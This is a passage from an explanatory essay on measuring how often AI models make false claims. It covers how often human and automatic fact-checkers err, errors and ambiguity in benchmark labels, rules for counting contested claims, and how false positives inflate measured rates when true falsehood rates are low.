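To measure how often checkers are right, researchers have to give them claims whose answers are already known. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues hid such claims in a test of people checking long research reports written by AI search systems. The checkers were PhD students who had each published a first-author paper in the relevant area. They wrote the research questions themselves, chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking, and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

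Despite these favourable conditions, the experts labelled only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). The researchers had put an error into 120 of the claims, and the other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported. The score therefore depends mainly on how many planted errors the experts caught. That number is between 64 (53%), if they accepted all 23 supported claims, and 87 (73%), if they wrongly rejected all 23.

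The experts' sensitivity to these errors was therefore between 53% and 73%. The same total is compatible with any specificity from 0% to 100%, so it can't be used to estimate how often experts flag a true claim.

The planted errors were easy to overlook. One sentence swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed the share of soil bacteria carrying a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. A third changed persistence from "among the factors" linked to language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. A checker who only confirmed that the cited paper existed and was on the right subject would accept all three.

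The experts are unlikely to have simply disagreed with the intended answers. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and how they had made them, the experts confirmed 99.3% of the labels, although knowing where an error is makes it much easier to accept. A more serious limit is that the result rests on about five people, since the test set had 15 reports, with three per expert. Another is that natural errors may be easier or harder to catch than the planted ones, which the researchers modelled on mistakes they had seen in a pilot study.

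The experts' first labels would have made poor reference labels, because a model that correctly flagged a planted error the experts had missed would have lost a point. The experts' score rose to 90.9% after they reviewed arguments from several model checkers, which is a form of rechecking.

### Errors in published reference labels

Huang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in datasets that other researchers use to test checkers. They ran their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, on three of these datasets and examined the cases where its verdict differed from the published label.

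The ExpertQA dataset contains sentences from model answers to questions that experts wrote, each labelled for how likely it is to be correct. Researchers used DeepFact-Eval to check 100 sentences labelled "definitely correct" and 100 labelled "definitely incorrect". Its verdict differed from the label on 90 of the 200. Fourteen of those 90 were not checkable statements, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question. The researchers drew 30 at random from the remaining 76 and gave them to experts who could see neither the original label nor the model's verdict. The experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval's verdict on 28 of the 30.

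If the same proportion held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 labels would be wrong, a very high error rate for labels at the two most confident ends of the scale. However, the experts were allowed to use language models while rechecking, so they might have picked up the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval. ExpertQA also records no reasons for its labels, so nobody can tell whether the original annotators had evidence that the new annotators lacked.

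Results on the other two datasets were more mixed. In SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts of research papers, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the evidence stored with the claim did not justify its label. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's explanation with DeepFact-Eval's without knowing which was which. They preferred the dataset's in six cases and DeepFact-Eval's in four, and could not decide in seven. In Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from model answers, the researchers attributed 32 of 36 disagreements to errors in the labels, but they were judging their own system.

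Some of the disputed labels are plainly false positives. For example, Factcheck-Bench marked as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Others are misses, as when ExpertQA accepted a statement that an in-memory database never saves data to disk, although many do. The researchers do not report how many of the wrong labels are of each kind, so readers cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity from the results. They also looked only at disagreements, which leaves out every claim that DeepFact-Eval and the original annotators both got wrong.

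### Why checkers get claims wrong

Fact-checkers sometimes disagree about a model's claim even when they have the same evidence. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of the automatic checker VERISCORE, both annotators saw the same claim, the sentence it came from and the same search results, up to ten per claim. They were not allowed to use their own knowledge or search further, and one of them had revised some labels after a check for blanks and broken rules. They still disagreed about whether the search results supported the claim in 58 of the 261 cases that both labelled (78% agreement, kappa 0.50). If each claim had one correct verdict, at least one annotator was wrong in each of those 58 cases, so the two were wrong an average of at least 11% of the time.

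Fact-checkers probably disagree partly because they differ in how strictly they treat partial support. Suppose a source confirms that an engineer designed a bridge but not the year given in the same claim. Amatya and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence states or clearly implies every part of it, including names and dates. Huang and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole sentences, but for their test on Factcheck-Bench they followed an earlier convention that counts "partially supported" as true. The bridge claim would fail under the stricter rule and pass under that convention, even if everyone read the source correctly. Even with a written rule, a checker must decide whether a passage "clearly implies" something.

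Labels can also be wrong when a claim is broader than the evidence for it. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind it found no convincing link for common variants, but a rare variant is known to increase the risk. The labeller seems to have matched the claim to the study's main finding without noticing that the claim was broader.

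In other cases, the claim itself is unclear. Factcheck-Bench includes the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975. This is correct for the Japanese company that runs the convenience stores, but the brand began with an American dairy shop in 1939. Splitting an answer into claims can create this kind of ambiguity by removing the words that showed which Lawson was meant. Sometimes splitting produces items that are not claims, as both of Amatya and colleagues' annotators judged 24 of the 300 items to be. A checker who has to choose between two labels will still give such an item one of them, and that label will count towards the measured rate of falsehood.

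When checkers have limited time, the main result is that they miss errors. To confirm that a sentence in a research report is right, a checker may have to read several papers in full, and Huang and colleagues say that a single hard claim can take hours. Their project used a little over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim including all later rounds of review. In their pilot study, checkers' attention fell during long sessions. Huang and colleagues also saw specialists slow down and make more mistakes on topics slightly outside their own, for example when a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning checked claims about giving them search tools.

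A second expert did not reliably fix this. Secondary annotators who knew the field less well often deferred to the first annotator or made the same superficial judgement, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate. The researchers give no figures for these pilot observations, but the observations are consistent with OpenAI's finding that its model grader tended to catch more real errors than human checkers did.

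Searching for evidence can mislead a checker. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* describes experiments in which ordinary Americans rated recent news articles with or without searching online first. In the fifth experiment, searching made people 10.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true and 15 points more likely to rate a true article as true. In the terms used here, searching lowered sensitivity and raised specificity.

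The wording of a search seems to affect the quality of its results. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned unreliable sites, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Low-quality results were associated with more belief in the false articles, but the researchers did not assign the results at random and so cannot be sure that they caused it. The participants were not trained checkers and judged whole articles, but a checker who searches for a model's exact words could have the same problem if those words come from an unreliable source.

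### Which figures measure sensitivity and which measure specificity

Planted errors measure sensitivity directly, because the researcher knows that each one is false. The experts' 53% to 73% is therefore a usable range for sensitivity to difficult errors in research reports. Measuring specificity requires claims that are known to be true, and 23 are too few for a precise estimate, even when their results are reported separately. If the experts had accepted all 23, their false-positive rate could still have been as high as 12% at 95% confidence.

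The audit by Amatya and colleagues comes closer to measuring VERISCORE's sensitivity and specificity. Its annotators confirmed 97% of VERISCORE's acceptances and 65% of its rejections, so the 65% is the precision of its rejections. Converting these figures to sensitivity and specificity requires the share of claims that VERISCORE rejects in ordinary output, because the audit deliberately sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

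In biographies by the untrained base model in their study, VERISCORE rejected about 56.5% of claims. Suppose that the confirmation rates from the audit apply to 1,000 such claims:

| | Really unsupported | Really supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 367 | 198 | 565 |
| Accepted | 13 | 422 | 435 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

VERISCORE's sensitivity would be 367 / 380 = 97%, and its specificity 422 / 620 = 68%. It would catch nearly every unsupported claim but also reject about a third of the supported ones. These estimates are rough because the audit pooled biographies with other answers and the output of six models, and because the confirmation rates leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably harder. "Unsupported" again includes claims that the evidence did not settle.

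Huang and colleagues report enough about their 621 test claims for us to calculate the sensitivity and specificity of several automatic checkers. Their "recall" is the share of supported claims that a checker accepts, which is its specificity if we treat supported claims as true. Recall, accuracy and precision together imply that about 380 of the claims were labelled "supported", and we can use that count to calculate sensitivity.

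| Automatic checker | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| VERISCORE | 77% | 37% |
| SAFE | 80% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 22% | 99% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 80% | 92% |

VERISCORE and SAFE judge claims from short search extracts and often reject a claim when the search finds nothing useful. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool, accepts sources that cover the right topic but do not confirm the details. It almost never flags a supported claim but misses nearly four out of five unsupported ones. The figures for DeepFact-Eval probably overstate its accuracy, because experts had revised the reference labels after reading its arguments.

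VERISCORE's specificity is much lower here than the rough 68% for biographies. The material is harder, and the unit also changed from claims to sentences. Huang and colleagues combined VERISCORE's verdicts on separate claims into one verdict per sentence, rejecting the sentence if any claim in it was rejected. If a checker accepts 68% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will accept a sentence made of three true claims only 0.68³ ≈ 31% of the time. A checker's specificity depends on the type of text, the evidence available and how much each label covers, so an evaluator can't simply copy it from one study to another.

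These test claims were not a random sample either, because the researchers preferred claims that were central to a report and gave extra weight to those that an earlier checker had rejected. The sample therefore likely includes more errors than ordinary output. It may also include more true claims that look suspicious, which would lower the measured specificity.

None of these studies measures how often human checkers flag true claims in a random sample of a model's output. When falsehoods are rare, this figure matters more than any other, because nearly all the claims are true. It also takes a lot of work to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a checker's false-positive rate is below 0.5%, an evaluator would need the checker to judge about 600 independent true claims without a single false positive. The evaluator would also have to establish that all 600 were true, using a more reliable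 method than the one being tested.

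## Claims on which there is no settled verdict

Careful checkers can reasonably disagree about a contested claim even when they have the same evidence, so rechecking cannot settle it the way it can correct a mistaken label. Neither "true" nor "false" can serve as the reference label for such a claim, so a checker's sensitivity and specificity are undefined on it. The evaluator must still decide how to count contested claims, and when falsehoods are rare, that decision can multiply the measured rate of falsehood.

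Disagreement alone does not identify contested claims. A claim may be clear even though one of three checkers misread the page about it. And three checkers who are each as likely to call a contested claim true as false will still all agree a quarter of the time. Having the checkers exchange evidence and reasons is more informative. If one of them then withdraws a label, that label was a mistake. If they understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the claim is probably contested.

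### Where the doubt comes from

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed test sets in which an automatic checker has to decide whether a document supports a statement. They found 159 ambiguous examples and sorted them by the main source of doubt:

- Contextual ambiguity (38% of the examples) arises when the document leaves something out. One document describes a fashion photographer whom it calls only "Richardson", and the statement is about Terry Richardson.
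- Linguistic ambiguity (30%) arises when the wording has more than one reasonable reading. After an offensive tweet, a spokesperson for the betting company Paddy Power said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The statement says that the company apologised.
- Knowledge-level ambiguity (20%) arises when the verdict depends on a fact that the document does not give and some checkers will not know. A document on the Araona language lists a consonant by its phonetic symbol, and the statement says that the language has the Spanish ñ.
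- Numerical ambiguity (10%) concerns how much rounding to allow. A document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds, and the statement says "around 198 pounds".

The remaining examples fit none of these descriptions.

A checker who can search beyond the document can easily look up the photographer's first name and the sound of ñ, but no search will settle whether the spokesperson's remark was an apology. The weight example hardly seems debatable, but Seo and colleagues counted an example as ambiguous even if only one of two reviewers saw a debatable point.

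Sometimes the evidence conflicts. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Besides the usual verdicts of "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", it uses "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which applies to between 6% and 8% of the claims in each part of the dataset. This label covers claims about events that sources legitimately interpret in different ways, and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. An evaluator who takes claims literally would count the second kind as true.

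Some conflicts in the evidence disappear once the claim is complete. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned search-engine questions into claims for a dataset later named AmbiFC. Annotators checked each claim against individual sections of a Wikipedia article. For 15% of the claims, at least one section supported the claim and another refuted it. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States. If the model's answer was about one of those countries, the evaluator can add the country's name to the claim, which then has a settled verdict.

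Experts can also agree on the evidence but classify it differently. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006), a reply to a study of the encyclopaedia's accuracy, gives the example of early human fossils that some specialists assign to *Homo sapiens* and others to *Homo heidelbergensis*. A claim that uses either name is correct under one classification and wrong under the other. The evaluator could avoid the problem only if the model had said that specialists disagree about the name, because that claim has a settled verdict.

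### The ClearFacts and GrayFacts study

Seo and colleagues took their examples from 14 public benchmarks. Before looking for labelling errors, they had a language model read each statement without its document and discard any that seemed ambiguous or unverifiable. This removed about 42% of the statements, including "Employees have 52 days to accept", which does not name the employer. They removed another 3% for copying the document's wording too closely. They then balanced the two labels, "attributable" (the document supports the statement) and "not attributable", which left 1,749 examples.

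The 42% does not measure how often claims lack a verdict, because the filter was deliberately strict and many of the statements it rejected would make sense to someone who could read the surrounding text. In a separate trial on 100 statements from each benchmark, the filter rejected between 6 and 85, depending on the benchmark. The researchers later found ambiguity even among the statements that had passed this first attempt to remove it.

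To avoid rereading everything, the researchers had four language models judge each example. In 40% of cases, at least one model disagreed with the published label. Three more model judges checked the models' reasoning for gaps and faulty steps, and the reasoning on 344 examples passed all three. Two of the researchers read each of these examples and recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable. They initially agreed on only 52% of the examples, so they rechecked many of the others to correct slips.

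| Result of the review | Examples | Share of the 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Published label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Published label right, model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |
| Not inspected by the authors | 1,405 | 80.3% |

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous examples into a set called GrayFacts. The rest, with the 117 labels corrected, became ClearFacts.

The review reduced the number of "not attributable" examples by about a fifth, from roughly 870 to 693, while the number of "attributable" examples rose from roughly 870 to 897. Only corrections could add "attributable" examples, so at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have changed "not attributable" to "attributable". If we treat unsupported statements as false, most of the mistakes that the review found were false positives. The selection method may have exaggerated this imbalance. The four models were instructed to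 accept strong implication as support, so their answers were probably more likely to conflict with a "not attributable" label than an "attributable" one.

The changes also affected the ranking of the automatic checkers. MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models each moved up one place. On GrayFacts, scored against the published labels, MiniCheck came first with 30.9 out of 100 on a measure that gives both labels equal weight. Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5, and o1, a much larger model, got 9.4.

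Seo and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways. The way examples were selected must also have contributed, because an example could enter GrayFacts only if a large language model had already rejected its label, and other large models are likely to make the same judgement. The new ranking may also be somewhat unfair to MiniCheck, because the review changed labels that large models disputed but left alone any that only MiniCheck would have disputed. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by leaving the four selecting models out of the ranking. They also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the examples and inspected only some of them.

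### How the counting rule changes the rate

Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims, of which 40 are clearly false, 120 are contested and 9,840 are clearly true. Checkers make no mistakes on the clear claims. Each careful checker has a one-in-three chance of marking any given contested claim false.

| Rule for contested claims | Contested claims counted as false | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count doubt as true | 0 | 0.40% |
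| Exclude them | 0 | 0.40% (40 of 9,880) |
| Majority vote of three checkers | about 31 | 0.71% |
| Share of checkers who say "false" | equivalent to 40 | 0.80% |
| Count doubt as false | 120 | 1.60% |
| Third category | reported separately | 0.40% false, 1.20% contested |

Under majority vote, a contested claim counts as false if at least two of the three checkers say so, which has a probability of

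3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 ≈ 26%.

With eleven checkers, the probability falls to 12% and the measured rate to 0.55%. As the panel grew further, the rate would approach 0.40%, or 1.60% if two-thirds of careful checkers leaned towards "false". Adding checkers therefore makes the result more repeatable, but it also pushes the rate towards one end of the range and hides a sizeable minority view.

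Counting the share of checkers who would mark a claim false avoids this, because a claim that one checker in three would mark false adds a third of a falsehood to the total. The resulting rate is the average of the rates that the individual checkers would report, so it includes their mistakes. If one of three checkers misreads the evidence for a clearly true claim and marks it false, that claim also adds a third of a falsehood.

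Excluding unsettled claims gives almost the same rate as counting them as true in this example, because removing 120 claims barely changes the total. The gap is larger when many claims are unsettled. In the data of Niwa and colleagues, exclusion gave 21% and counting unsettled claims as true gave 13%. Under exclusion, a model's rate also falls if it replaces a false claim with one too vague to judge.

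A third category keeps the most information, but checkers have to be able to recognise which claims belong in it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' first automatic system labelled a claim as conflicting whenever it found one piece of evidence for the claim and one against. Even with evidence collected by human annotators, only 10% of the claims it put in this category belonged there, often because it had misclassified added context as a refutation. Later systems do better overall, and *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies of up to 75% on the dataset's development set. However, only 7.6% of the claims in that set are labelled conflicting, so a system could reach 92% without ever identifying one.

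The rule for counting contested claims can change which model looks better. Suppose a second model also makes 10,000 claims, with 70 clearly false and 30 contested. Its falsehood rate is higher than the first model's if contested claims count as true (0.70% against 0.40%), but lower if they count as false (1.00% against 1.60%).

Better statistics cannot remove the range from 0.40% to 1.60%. For n claims, with F clearly false and C contested, the rate runs from

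F / n to (F + C) / n,

depending on the rule, and the width of the range is C / n. With 10,000 claims, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.12 percentage points around the lower rate and 0.25 around the upper one. With a million claims in the same proportions, the margins would shrink to about 0.01 and 0.02, but the two rates would still be 1.2 points apart. The example already assumes that we know the status of every claim, so there is nothing left to estimate. The range comes from the definition of a falsehood, unlike the uncertainty that arises when nobody knows how often checkers err.

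The same 120 contested claims would matter much less for a model with 2,000 clearly false claims. Its rate would be between 20.0% and 21.2%, a difference few readers would care about. When a model's rate is near zero, the contested claims can outnumber the clear falsehoods, and the result then depends largely on the rule for counting contested claims.

### What counted as an error in Britannica

A dispute over what counts as an error became public in 2006. In December 2005, the journal Nature had published a comparison of science articles in Encyclopædia Britannica and Wikipedia. According to Nature (2006), its news staff sent 50 pairs of articles to independent scholars without identifying the source of each article, and received 42 usable reviews. From the reviewers' comments, the staff counted 123 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Britannica and 162 in Wikipedia, or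 about 2.9 and 3.9 per article.

Encyclopædia Britannica replied that dozens of its supposed inaccuracies were not errors, and demanded a retraction. Some of its objections concerned plain mistakes by reviewers. One reviewer had changed the name of the Italian town Crotone to "Crotona", although the official American list of place names gives Britannica's spelling as the preferred one. In another case, the two sides had different evidence. Newswatch's *Britannica bites back in Wikipedia row* (2006) reports that a reviewer dated a book by the physicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar to 1943, while Britannica gave 1942 and cited the Library of Congress.

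Checking sources more carefully would not have resolved two other objections. One was about what an encyclopaedia article should include. A reviewer wanted the article on the Nobel Prize to say that Carl von Ossietzky received the 1935 Peace Prize in 1936, but Britannica had put this detail in its article on Ossietzky and called leaving it out elsewhere an editorial judgement. The other was about a question that specialists dispute, and the reviewer took one side by preferring *Homo heidelbergensis* to "early *Homo sapiens*".

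Nature refused to retract. It acknowledged that it had not checked its reviewers' assertions and that some might be wrong. But it argued that these errors would not have favoured either encyclopaedia, because the reviewers did not know which one they were reading. It also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points.

This defence supports the ranking better than it supports the counts. If every objection that Britannica disputed were invalid, at least 62 of the 123 would remain, so its total could be anywhere from 62 to 123, depending on what counts as an error. The ratio between the encyclopaedias is uncertain too. If the reviewers had raised 50 invalid objections to each, the correct totals would be 73 for Britannica and 112 for Wikipedia. The difference would still be 39, but Wikipedia would have 53% more errors instead of 32% more.

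Even when review is blind, reviewers may raise more invalid objections to one side than to the other. An encyclopaedia that omits detail to suit general readers will still attract more complaints about omissions. A comparison between two language models has the same weakness if one model's output contains more contested claims.

### Noise, information or a stated standard

Much research on automatic checkers assumes that each claim has one correct label and that any disagreement with that label is an error. In *Verify with Caution*, for example, Godbole and Jia (2025) treat the error rate calculated from human labels as the true one and measure how far five automatic checkers depart from it. They found that checkers with similar average accuracy can err in opposite directions. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by about 12 percentage points, while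 a version of MiniCheck overestimated it by about 11.

Some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent error may have come from the human labels. Seo and colleagues reviewed 100 examples from the same source, half of them labelled "not attributable". After the review, only 31 examples had that label and 13 were classed as ambiguous. The review relied partly on related models, so it does not prove that GPT-4 Turbo was right, but it shows how an evaluator who assumes a single correct label can conclude that a checker is biased when the labels are doubtful. Evaluators cannot calculate sensitivity and specificity without that assumption, which is reasonable for the spelling of Crotone but not for claims such as the one about early humans.

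Aroyo and Welty, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Plank have argued that disagreement between annotators often carries information about the material and should be kept. *ViClaim* (2025), a dataset of claims in videos, supports this view. Its annotators were monitored closely, and the paper attributes much of their disagreement to ambiguity in the material rather than careless work. Researchers often preserve such disagreement with a "soft label", the share of annotators who chose each answer. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm, three annotators labelled each item, and 16% of the items received a soft label of one-third or two-thirds.

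Soft labels have clear benefits for training models. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that models trained on them matched the spread of human answers more closely, reducing a standard measure of the difference by 32% on average, with no loss of accuracy. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that soft labels improved accuracy even in tasks meant to have one right answer per item. But labels that are useful for training are not necessarily good for counting falsehoods. A soft label of one-third could come from a checker who misread a page or from one with a reasonable objection, and readers can't tell which from the number.

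Asking checkers directly whether a claim is ambiguous can separate these cases. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. It found that individual annotators could recognise ambiguous examples and that ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels. A single checker can therefore report doubt that a forced choice between "true" and "false" would hide.

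*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for model graders in general. It uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that one rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 100 checkers split evenly on a claim. Half may be sure that it is false and half that it is true, or all of them may find both verdicts reasonable and pick one arbitrarily, and the votes would be the same in either case. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forcing raters to choose one answer cannot, in general, distinguish such cases, even if raters make no mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every reasonable answer, or adding a "maybe" option for those who find both reasonable.

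In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item that let raters mark every reasonable answer was as useful for choosing a model grader as three ratings that forced a single choice. Forced choices also gave lower estimates of how common a property was. This makes sense because a rater who finds both answers reasonable but picks "no" is not counted among those who would accept "yes". The simulations do not show how large these effects would be for factual claims, and the paper's case study is about toxic comments. The evaluator must also still choose how many checkers have to find "false" reasonable before a claim is counted as false. Guerdan and colleagues call this choice "a policy determination".

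An evaluator can make that decision openly by writing down an evidence standard in advance. The checker then decides whether evidence of a specified kind contradicts the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested whether their evidence justified the verdict by showing it to a second annotator who had not seen the original fact-check. The two verdicts differed for about a quarter of the claims, and new annotators repeated the work on those. The researchers discarded any claim on which the verdicts still differed. This makes the remaining labels more consistent, but the discarded claims probably included many of the most contested ones. Anyone who leaves such claims out of a falsehood rate should at least report how many there were. Huang and colleagues instead keep an "inconclusive" label and publish the reasons for each verdict so that others can challenge it. They also number the versions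 of their benchmark so that readers can tell which set of labels a score is based on.

The standard used can greatly affect verdicts on contested claims. Seo and colleagues first told their models that a document could support a statement by strong implication. In a second test, they told the models to reject any statement containing information missing from the document, and gave nine worked examples. Between the two tests, the share of GrayFacts statements that o1 accepted fell from about 86% to 60%, while its score on ClearFacts rose from 85.4 to 88.7. The second test changed both the rule and the examples, so their effects can't be separated.

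Readers can see a written standard, and they can recalculate the rate under another rule if the evaluator also reports the number of contested claims. For the model with 10,000 claims, a report of "0.40% clearly false and a further 1.20% contested" gives them both ends of the range. The choice of standard can still be arbitrary, however. Two evaluators with different standards will publish different rates for the same claims, and checkers may disagree about how to apply either standard. The evaluator needs to fix the standard before seeing the labels, because a developer who chooses it afterwards can publish 0.40% or 1.60% from the same data.

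## How labelling errors distort a rate near zero

A measured falsehood rate can be several times too high even if every claim has a settled verdict and the checkers rarely make mistakes. When nearly all of a model's claims are true, checkers have far more chances to flag a true claim than to miss a false one, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

### The formula for the measured rate

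If a share π of a model's claims are false, the checker flags a share Se of them, which adds Se × π to the measured rate. The other 1 − π of the claims are true, and the checker wrongly flags a share f = 1 − Sp of those. The measured rate is therefore

p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

A checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, tested on claims of which 10% are false, gives 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5%, as in the first two-by-two table. The same formula can be written as

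p = f + (Se − f)π,

which is a straight line that starts at f when π is zero. As the true rate approaches zero, the measured rate approaches the checker's false-positive rate. With an f of 1%, a model that makes no false claims at all still gets a measured rate of about 1%.

Missed falsehoods lower the measured rate by a fixed proportion. A checker with 90% sensitivity misses a tenth of falsehoods whether the true rate is 20% or 0.2%. False positives instead add f(1 − π), where f is the share of true statements wrongly marked false and π is the true rate of falsehood. This amount stays close to f when π is small. If f is 1%, false positives add 0.990 percentage points at a true rate of 1%, making the measured rate about twice the true one, and 0.999 points at a true rate of 0.1%, making it about eleven times the true one.

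False positives outnumber the real falsehoods once f(1 − π) is greater than π, or

f > π / (1 − π).

At low rates, this is almost the same as f > π.

The two kinds of error cancel when the false positives equal the misses, f(1 − π) = (1 − Se)π, which happens at

π = f / (f + 1 − Se).

A checker with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity measures the rate correctly when 9.1% of claims are false. Out of 10,000 claims, about 909 would be false, and the checker would miss 91 of them and wrongly flag 91 true ones. These errors cancel, so the measured rate would be exactly right despite 182 wrong labels. Below 9.1% the measured rate is too high, and above it too low. An evaluator who tested this checker on a set with 9% false claims could easily conclude that it measures rates accurately, then use it on a model with a true rate of 0.5%, where the measured rate would be almost three times as high.

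### Ten thousand claims, fifty of them false

Take the same checker and a model with a true rate of 0.50%. The expected counts for 10,000 claims, rounded to whole claims, are:

| | Really false | Really true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked false | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| Marked true | 5 | 9,850 | 9,855 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The measured rate is 1.45%, almost three times the true rate. Although the checker labels about 99% of all claims correctly, only 45 of the 145 claims that the evaluator would report as falsehoods are actually false, a precision of 31%.

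A more sensitive checker that caught all 50 falsehoods but still had a false-positive rate of 1% would make the result slightly worse, raising the measured rate to 1.50%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% while leaving sensitivity at 90% would lower the measured rate to 0.55% and raise precision to 82%.

The next table applies the original checker, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, to models with different true rates.

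| True rate | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 5% | 5.45% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 1.45% | 31% |
| 0.2% | 1.18% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. A checker that was good enough for one generation of models can therefore become inadequate as models improve. When few claims are false, the share of flags that are wrong is close to f / p, the false-positive rate divided by the measured rate. In the running example it is 1% / 1.45%, or 69%.

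A checker's sensitivity (Se) and false-positive rate (f) vary with the material, so both must be averaged over the claims used to calculate the rate. A checker with the 80% sensitivity and 92% specificity that DeepFact-Eval had on research reports would flag about 8.4% of claims from a model whose true rate of falsehood is 0.5%. Fewer than one in twenty of those flags would be correct.

### Comparing two models

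Evaluators often hope that labelling errors will cancel when the same checker grades two models. This is partly right. If Se and f are the same for both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

p₁ − p₂ = (Se − f)(π₁ − π₂).

When one checker measures two models, the false-positive rate added to both results cancels in the difference, and it affects only the multiplier on the true difference. Suppose one model has a true rate of 0.8% and another 0.2%. The checker in the running example gives 1.71% and 1.18%. These rates put the models in the right order, and their difference of 0.53 percentage points is close to the true difference of 0.60.

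Labelling errors distort the ratio between the models' rates much more. The first model's true rate of false claims is four times the second's, but its measured rate is only 1.45 times as high. A developer who halved a model's true rate from 0.50% to 0.25% would see the measured rate fall by only 15%. Companies usually report improvements as percentages or multiples, and false positives make both too small.

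False positives also make a difference harder to detect, because they add random variation to both rates. With 10,000 independent claims from each model and perfect labels, the true rates of 0.8% and 0.2% would differ by about six standard errors. The measured rates differ by only 3.2 standard errors. The evaluator needs about 3.6 times as many claims to separate the models as clearly as perfect labels would.

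All this assumes that the checker is equally accurate for both models. One model may give more exact figures, or write more about recent events or topics that search engines cover badly, and any of these could raise the false-positive rate for its claims. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 1.5% of the better model's true claims and 0.9% of the worse model's. With 90% sensitivity for both, the measured rates are 1.68% for the better model and 1.61% for the worse. The 0.6-point difference in false-positive rates reverses the ranking, even though the worse model makes four times as many false claims. At true rates of 20% and 5%, the same difference would hardly affect the comparison.

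### From single claims to whole answers

Some evaluations count the answers that contain at least one error. This magnifies false positives because a single one is enough to spoil an answer. If an answer contains k true claims and the checker's errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per claim, the probability that an error-free answer with 40 claims is counted as containing a falsehood is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it is about one in three.

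Errors are unlikely to be exactly independent. One outdated page can lead a checker to reject several related claims in the same answer, which concentrates the false positives in fewer answers. The average stays at 0.2 false positives per answer however they are distributed. The share of answers with at least one could range from 0.5%, if the checker always rejected all 40 claims together, to 20%, if no answer had more than one.

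The running example contains enough claims for 250 answers of this length. If falsehoods and labelling errors each occur independently from claim to claim, 18% of the answers contain a false claim, but the checker would report 44%.

Answer length also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the discrepancy to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. Each extra claim could be a real error or a correct claim wrongly marked as one, and both possibilities make the response-level figure understate the improvement.

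An evaluator can limit the problem by counting only serious errors. For results published with GPT-5, OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, on ChatGPT conversations. It found errors in 4.5% of the model's claims and an average of 7.2 correct claims per response. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. OpenAI reports errors in 4.8% of responses, but that figure covers only major errors, whereas the claim-level figure includes minor ones. Errors may also cluster in the same responses, which would explain some of the gap. Counting only major errors probably removes many disputes over small details, but evaluators would need to test the grader on major errors to learn how many false positives remain.

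### The same problem in surveys and content moderation

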